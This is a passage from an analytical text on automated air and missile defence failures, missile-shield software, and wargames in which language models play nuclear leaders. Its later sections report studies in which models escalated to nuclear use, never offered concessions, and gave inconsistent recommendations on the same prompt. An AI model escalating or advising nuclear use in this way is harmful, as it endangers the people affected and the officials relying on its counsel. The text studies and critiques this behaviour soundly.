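They also had something to compare the alarm with. American officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because sensor data reached them separately from NORAD's analysis. Petrov could compare the computer's report with the lack of confirmation and with what he knew about the software. Without other information, a person has to accept the machine's conclusion or guess.

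Officers did not always have clear permission to doubt a warning. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. After that month's false alarms, new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. Podvig thinks it might have helped if the checklists had included an option for an officer who did not trust the equipment and did not know why it was malfunctioning. Petrov had to act without such an option. The designers of his system were proud that computers did the assessing, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook.

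Podvig imagines a sophisticated AI program's assessment of the situation replacing the false numbers of 1980. An officer who doubted the assessment could still telephone NORAD, but the call would do little to resolve the doubt if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

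## How automated air and missile defence has worked under human supervision

A crew defending a ship or a base against a missile may have only seconds to decide, compared with the minutes available to the officers who doubted false alarms in the Cold War. Armed forces have therefore automated part of this work since the 1950s, usually with someone on hand to stop the machines. Air and missile defence systems have the longest record of automated firing under human supervision, and official inquiries have examined several of their failures in detail.

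### Who decides what, from SAGE to Patriot

In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computer network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. The computers combined radar reports, tracked each aircraft and worked out where a fighter could intercept it. They could also steer some fighters and missiles by radio. Officers at the screens decided whether a track was hostile and what to send against it. Bombers would have taken hours to arrive, so the officers had time to make these decisions.

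Sprint, a nuclear-armed interceptor of the 1970s, had to destroy its target within about 15 seconds of launch. It belonged to Safeguard, a system that guarded missile silos in North Dakota for a few months. An attacker could surround its warheads with light decoys, which look like warheads in space but slow down sooner in air. Safeguard therefore launched Sprint only once the attack had reached the atmosphere, when a warhead was seconds from its target, and the interceptor accelerated at about 100 times the force of gravity. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on the US Army's air defences, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that once people had given Safeguard permission to start, the computer ran the battle.

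Later systems let the crew choose how much to delegate.

| System | What the machine does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, from 1958 | Tracks aircraft and calculates how to intercept them | Whether each track is hostile, and what to send |
| Sprint and Safeguard, 1975–76 | Selects warheads, launches and steers the interceptors | Whether to let the system start |
| Phalanx, ships, from 1980 | Finds and fires at whatever is about to hit the ship | When to switch it on, and when to stop it |
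| Aegis, ships, from 1983 | Tracks many objects at once; in its most automatic setting, fires at those that match the crew's rules | The rules and the setting; in slower settings, each shot |
| Patriot, land, from 1984 | Classifies each track; in automatic mode, also fires | In semi-automatic mode, each shot; in automatic mode, only whether to stop one |

An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. That logic suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, where nearly everything coming down would be a warhead or a decoy and a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they needed it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step, and they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in the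 1991 Gulf War. Scientists still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but Hawley says that the army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust the automatic mode too much.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

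The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what its crew had reported at the time.

| | What the computer recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent in the last half-minute or so |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
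| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles off the centre line | A turn into an attack position |

The military code probably came from the airfield. The sailor checking the airliner's transponder, which identifies an aircraft by radio, had selected the plane as it took off. But his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the runway for almost 90 seconds, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else objected.

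The error about height is harder to explain, because the man who reported a descent had a display showing a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he unconsciously altered new information to fit the attack he expected. He was reportedly yelling by the end. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the height on his own console, but he passed the report on without checking because he had always found his colleagues reliable. The large screens in front of the captain could not show current height.

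Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off. When it was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute left to decide.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out, and this weakens the argument for trusting the machine. Even with accurate reports, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him from a military airfield during a gunfight and ignoring his warnings. Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, while General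 George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been.

The military was judging itself when it cleared the crew and put most of the blame on Iran. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly. That ship wasn't in a gunfight, which suggests that a crew with some attention to spare could have interpreted the information correctly.

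### Two aircraft over Iraq

The crew of the Vincennes misread largely accurate information from the ship's combat system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their software.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft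 used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired at the Tornado and killed both men aboard. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

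Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the false missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

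The Washington Post (2004) reported the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. On Hawley's account, they may never have looked at the jet. All three groups were misled by the same kind of error, a false track, and the interceptor found the aircraft by itself.

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. The two rates differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. As with the false nuclear alarms, even a very rare error made up a large share of the engagements.

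### Twenty-three hours and 59 minutes of boredom

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the manufacturer and the army did not fully fix the problem, and crews never learned of it in training. Their drills rewarded speed and correct procedure, so they became good at the routine but did not learn when to doubt it.

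This is automation bias across an institution. In the laboratory experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, people followed bad automated advice even though better instruments contradicted it. Patriot crews had fewer instruments to compare, and their superiors had told them the system's advice was good.

They had also lost skills. People who only monitor a machine get little practice at the job it does, so they become slower to notice a fault and worse at taking over. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic, even if its manual requires human control.

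In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task and offered them advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among people who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make wary recruits trust it too much.

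Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a quick series of pictures marked as friend or enemy, then asked them whether to fire on one of the pictures with its mark removed. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, people changed their answer more than half the time. No lives were at stake in either experiment, and neither reproduced the long boredom that worried Vane.

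Experts disagree about how much control to give back to the crew. The Defense Science Board wanted more human involvement. The Air Force went further after the second shootdown and refused to let Patriot units fire without its specific approval. Getting that approval usually takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks that people who interfere too much can also lose the battle, especially when many missiles arrive at once. He would rather have crews who know from long practice when to trust the machine. By 2017 the army had changed its procedures and some of its training, but crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

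On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had fired drones and missiles at the ship's group. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a navy investigation found failures in both the equipment and the people using it. The identification system and a data link had been breaking down for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know the identification system was down. Some people also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The navy judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", a much harsher verdict than Rogers, the captain of the USS Vincennes, received.

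These cases make supervision look unreliable partly because inquiries investigate disasters. Nobody has published a count of the times a crew correctly stopped a Patriot or an Aegis ship from firing, and without one nobody can say how often supervision works. The inquiries do show why supervision failed in these cases. The Vincennes crew had the correct information but not the time or calm to use it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only about a minute, and almost nothing to check the software against.

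### The program that nobody could rehearse

If supervisors can't reliably catch a machine's mistakes in time, its software has to be right. Computer scientists argued about whether such software was possible after President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983. Reagan wanted a shield, partly in space, that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight.

David Parnas, who had often advised the Pentagon on software, resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's panel on battle computing on 28 June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system's software. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will presumably hold 15, because a small change in load has a small effect. Software lacks this continuity. One wrong digit can change everything a program does, and a large program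 can be in far too many states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. Programmers cope by putting software to use and repairing it when it fails.

SDI would not allow this. Nobody could rehearse a nuclear war. The Soviet Union would choose decoys and tactics that the programmers had never seen, and would attack SDI's satellites and computers. The battle would end before anyone could correct an error. Parnas argued that nobody could know beforehand that the software would work, not that it would certainly fail. In a teaching case on the dispute, Bowyer (2002) presents this as an objection of principle, which better computers would not remove.

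The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, replied in December 1985. They agreed that the contractors' early designs, in which central computers coordinated the whole battle, needed software that nobody could build reliably. They proposed that each battle station work mostly alone instead. Each station's program would then be simpler, and engineers could test a few stations and infer how hundreds would behave. Two stations might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the government could buy extra interceptors to make up for the waste.

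This dealt well with the system's size but less well with the enemy. A thousand stations running the same program can all fall for the same unfamiliar decoy, and testing ten of them against familiar decoys would not reveal this weakness. Parnas also objected that the stations would need one another's data to track warheads and tell them apart from decoys, so they could not really work alone.

Patriot provided a small test of his argument on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. The Register (2004) reproduces the findings of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government. The Patriot battery there had failed to track the Scud because of a software error. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer stored one-tenth as a binary number that was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous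 running, the error had grown:

*100 hours = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds*

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. The fault therefore mattered only in a real war, as Parnas would have predicted. Programmers had already found and corrected it, but the new software reached Dhahran a day late. In an all-out nuclear attack, there might be no time to correct a fault in the defence software.

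Testing isn't sufficient either. Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft had shown up in tests well before 2003, but the people responsible did not act on it.

### Golden Dome and the price of 30 seconds

SDI never produced its missile shield, but the United States is trying again. President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit, including some designed to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their rockets are still burning. A missile is easiest to see then and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but a long-range solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes.

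A rough calculation shows what this means for human control. Suppose sensors need 60 of the 180 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor averages four kilometres a second. Its reach depends on how long somebody takes to approve the shot:

*reach = 4 km/s × (180 − 60 − decision time)*

Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most are out of reach at any moment. If they are evenly spread, the number needed to keep one within reach is the Earth's surface area divided by the area one interceptor can cover.

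| Time to decide | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 km | About 700 |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | About 1,250 |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | About 2,800 |

Allowing a minute for a human decision would therefore quadruple the size of the fleet. Against ten missiles launched together from one place, the fleet would range from about 7,000 to 28,000 interceptors. This calculation ignores the interceptors' altitude and many other factors, but the result is of the same order as the estimate by critics cited in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*, who say that stopping ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. A government that wanted to save money would have a strong reason to approve boost-phase shots under preset rules.

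The Pentagon has said little about who would approve them. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said in November 2026 that the programme's command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that few details were available.

Golden Dome's orbital interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies have passed the first of four trials, which included sending sensor data to interceptors. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists test flights from 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and possible purchases from 2030. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says he will go ahead with production only if the interceptors prove affordable and can be built in large enough numbers.

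Golden Dome's future may depend first on funding. The Pentagon wants a basic system by the summer of 2028 and a complete one by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that did everything Trump ordered. In November 2026 Senate appropriators objected to how the Pentagon was funding the programme and asked for an independent estimate. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts that the programme will survive a change of president.

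### When a shield looks like part of an attack

Phalanx and Patriot fire at objects approaching a place they guard, which makes the software's task fairly simple. Few harmless objects fly toward a warship at several times the speed of sound. A missile has nobody aboard, and a delay in firing at it can kill the ship's whole crew. A drone that hunts for soldiers in a town has to tell people apart, and delaying its attack usually means only losing a target. Missile defence is therefore close to a best case for automation, but even there the worst mistakes were attacks on aircraft with people aboard.

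Interception is also less likely to escalate fighting. In the earlier model of Eastland and Westland, violence increased because each side answered with more drones than it had received. If Westland instead shoots the drones down over its own territory, Eastland has no new attack to retaliate against.

Boost-phase defence does not fit this description because it would destroy rockets over or near the country that launched them, within a minute or two, when a satellite launch can look much like an attack. In 1995 Russian radar crews had time to track a Norwegian research rocket until they could see it was not heading towards them. An orbital interceptor that waited that long would miss. If one fired automatically at a rocket carrying a weather satellite, that would be an unprovoked attack that no leader had ordered.

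Even a shield that never made such a mistake could frighten a rival. Suppose Eastland has 100 nuclear missiles and Westland's shield can stop 20. If Eastland fires first, 80 get through, so the shield looks almost useless. But if Westland strikes first and destroys 85 of Eastland's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 15. Eastland can no longer retaliate, even though Westland has added no offensive weapons. Eastland might respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or planning to launch on warning. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they limited missile defences by treaty.

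The effect depends on what the shield protects. Safeguard defended missile silos, which made American retaliation more certain without protecting American cities from Soviet retaliation. Guetlein said in a speech that Golden Dome's first stage is to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Leaders protected from a surprise attack could be less hurried during a false alarm, which would help both sides. But a shield large enough to stop North Korea's missiles might also stop whatever missiles China had left after an American first strike, and Chinese planners can't assume Washington would never try one.

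Adversaries can't assume that the shield would fail, either. In a later essay, Parnas argued that an untested shield would give both sides a reason to add missiles, because the Americans could not rely on it and the Soviets could not assume it would fail. Guetlein has defended the secrecy around Golden Dome as a way to avoid informing adversaries. That secrecy also leaves them to guess how well the shield works, and a cautious planner in Beijing or Moscow will lean toward a high estimate.

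## What simulated crises and recent drone wars show about escalation

The record of missile defence shows how a crew and its machine deal with an incoming object, but it is less helpful for understanding how two governments would react to each other's machines over hours or days. Researchers have mostly studied that question through wargames, in which people or, more recently, language models play out an invented crisis. Armies have also fought several wars with large numbers of drones since 2022.

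### From human players to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an early game of this kind. Players used the settings on their autonomous systems to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away his steering wheel. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. The result fits the theory of a flash war, but RAND called its study exploratory. Because a wargame's rules and umpires determine what its machines do, the game is better evidence of what defence analysts expect than of how real swarms would behave.

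In 2024 two overlapping groups of researchers used language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as players in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. All these models are now obsolete, but later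 studies have followed the same general approach.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The study that drew the most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a rising power against a declining one, a race for minerals, a standoff over territory, a threat to the regime and the fear of a first strike.

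On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and picked an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had finished. They picked from 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis but gave the models only descriptions.

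The scoring rules matter for the results. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a lead of five points won the game. Any nuclear-level action, even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, also carried a 5% to 15% chance of an "accident", which replaced the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

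| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, both by accident |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself. The wins leave that game out.

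No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Opponents rarely de-escalated after nuclear strikes. In Payne's appendix, they did so after 4 of 28 uses at the tactical level or above (14%), though his main text gives 18%.

### The last turn

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. Near the end of the race for minerals, when it was behind and had no turns left to recover, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won. Claude had done well in the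 games without a deadline by escalating further than its opponents, but it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, because he used different scenarios for the two groups of games. Some of the deadline prompts also strongly encouraged escalation. The first-strike prompt told the model that hesitation meant annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that then used nuclear weapons was partly following instructions. The race for minerals is a fairer test, since no country's survival was at stake, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there too. But that scenario also gave everything to whoever was ahead on the final turn. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2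 held back. Those rounds are the closest thing to a proper comparison, but they are not among the 21 games.

This kind of deadline also differs from the shortage of time that worries critics of autonomous weapons. The models had as long to work on the last turn as on the first, but on the last turn they could no longer wait and act later. Their position was closer to the German general staff's in July 1914 than to a sailor's at a Phalanx console.

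### What the 95% counts

In 20 of the study's 21 games, or 95%, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons at least once. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports this correctly. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) is wrong because the figure is a share of games, but most people who heard of the study heard that version.

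The difference is large because a game contains many decisions. An average game had nearly 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a fixed chance *p* of being nuclear use, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one use in a game = 1 − (1 − p)^31*

A 9% chance of nuclear use at each choice is enough to produce it in about 95% of games. This is only a rough guide, because real choices in a crisis affect one another, but it agrees with the data. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that no model picked tactical nuclear use or anything higher in more than 11% of its actions.

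Even "95% of games" may be too high. Payne counted a game if either side reached option 450, a tactical strike on a military target, or any option above it. But two of those higher options, 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it hadn't detonated any. Payne mentions three cases in which a model threatened the other's cities though neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games that went no further, the true figure would be 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

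The LessWrong critique also objects that accidents only made actions more severe. It counts 46 accidents, and Payne's totals include the resulting actions. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers every nuclear-level action, including mere announcements.

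Still, 81% would be an alarming result, given that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is harder to tell whether the models or the game produced it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

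In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the game. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, let them write their own moves and gave them no goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its free-form moves as well as its goals, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could answer the question. Surprisingly, nobody had done this before the 95% figure was reported around the world.

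### The same question, five times

Jensen and his colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. Eight models each read a short description of a nuclear-policy problem and recommended one option from a list, with no opponent and no turns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

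In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or attack least often, in 8% of responses, and GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

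That looks very different from Payne's result, although both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the gap again comes from the difference between counting decisions and counting games. By the formula above, a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would produce at least one use in about 47% of games of the same length as Payne's. The rest could come from an opponent who escalates, a score that rewards aggression, or prompts about national survival.

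Jensen and colleagues tested sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, but they did not test deadlines. Mentioning a strategic strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies rather than prejudice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

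For a military staff, the most useful finding is that the models often answered the same escalation prompt inconsistently. All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation and couldn't know that the next attempt might contradict it. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

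### What a chatbot president can show about a drone

These simulations are weak evidence about fielded weapons. The software in a Patriot battery or a loitering munition classifies a signal and fires or doesn't. It doesn't judge the enemy's credibility, draw on deterrence theory or offer concessions. A language model playing a president can do all of these, and it acts in turns, at a pace the researcher sets. Even if Payne's figure is exactly right, it doesn't show whether two drone swarms would set each other off, and neither would a finding that language models never escalate.

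The simulations bear more directly on the use of language models as advisers. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of them. But staff officers already use such models. Jensen and colleagues cite a Washington Post report from March 2026 that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. The experiments show that the same model can look restrained in one test and reckless in another, depending on the goal, the deadline and even the wording. A government that tested its model only on calm, open-ended problems could therefore get unexpectedly reckless advice in a crisis.

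The simulations cannot show whether an AI adviser would make war more likely than a human adviser would. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put human experts through the same scenarios, and nobody has measured what a president would do with the advice. Panda and Reddie think that games played entirely by language models yield data only about those models. League and Dawson agree, but argue that the models are worth studying because they are becoming part of how governments make decisions.

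### Nobody in the drone

Real incidents are more reassuring, at least when the thing destroyed is a drone. In *Game of Drones* (2019), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist now at MIT, asked what happens after the other side shoots one down. When he first reported on this question, the usual argument was that drones make the use of force more likely because they keep pilots out of danger.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports war games in which national security professionals responded to an enemy shooting down an American military aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others, but the games were otherwise identical. Players who had lost a drone retaliated with more restraint, and a survey experiment on military officers supported the result. Lin-Greenberg expected this because losing a drone gives a government less reason to weaken the enemy's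 forces before they can do more harm, and because it makes people less angry.

Two incidents over the Turkish-Syrian border fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, one of the jet's two crew members died, and Russia might have reacted less strongly if both had survived.

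The best-known case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), the loss could have started a broader war, given the tensions at the time, but did not because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that they might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. An Iranian general said his forces had also had a crewed American plane in range and had chosen not to fire. People on both sides thus treated the missing crew as a reason for restraint, and they had time to do so.

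Restraint after each loss does not guarantee fewer wars. If losing a drone matters little to governments, they will send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government retaliates seriously after 20% of its losses of crewed aircraft but only 4% of its losses of drones. It will retaliate seriously just as often if it loses five times as many drones as it would have lost crewed aircraft, and twice as often if it loses ten times as many. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones may encourage governments to use force more readily, but his experiments did not measure how much more. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that drone use has spread without necessarily provoking major military responses, although Lin-Greenberg says in the article that people expected drones to lead to more escalation.

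His finding is also limited to drones being shot down and doesn't cover attacks in which drones kill people. In January 2024 an uncrewed attack drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded within a week by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has involved more drones than any other, but people made all the major decisions to escalate it. Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion in 2022, Russian commanders chose to attack the power grid that autumn, and Western governments argued for months before letting Ukraine fire their missiles into Russia. In 2025, Operation Spiderweb, which Ukraine's leaders had planned for about 18 months, damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Posen feared that this kind of attack might frighten a government into using its nuclear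 weapons, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

The accidents that did happen are more informative. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The first reports called it Russian, which would have meant an attack on a NATO member. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. In September 2025 around 20 Russian drones entered Poland, either by mistake or as a test. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland asked its allies for consultations. In both cases governments had hours to find out what had happened before anyone expected them to respond.

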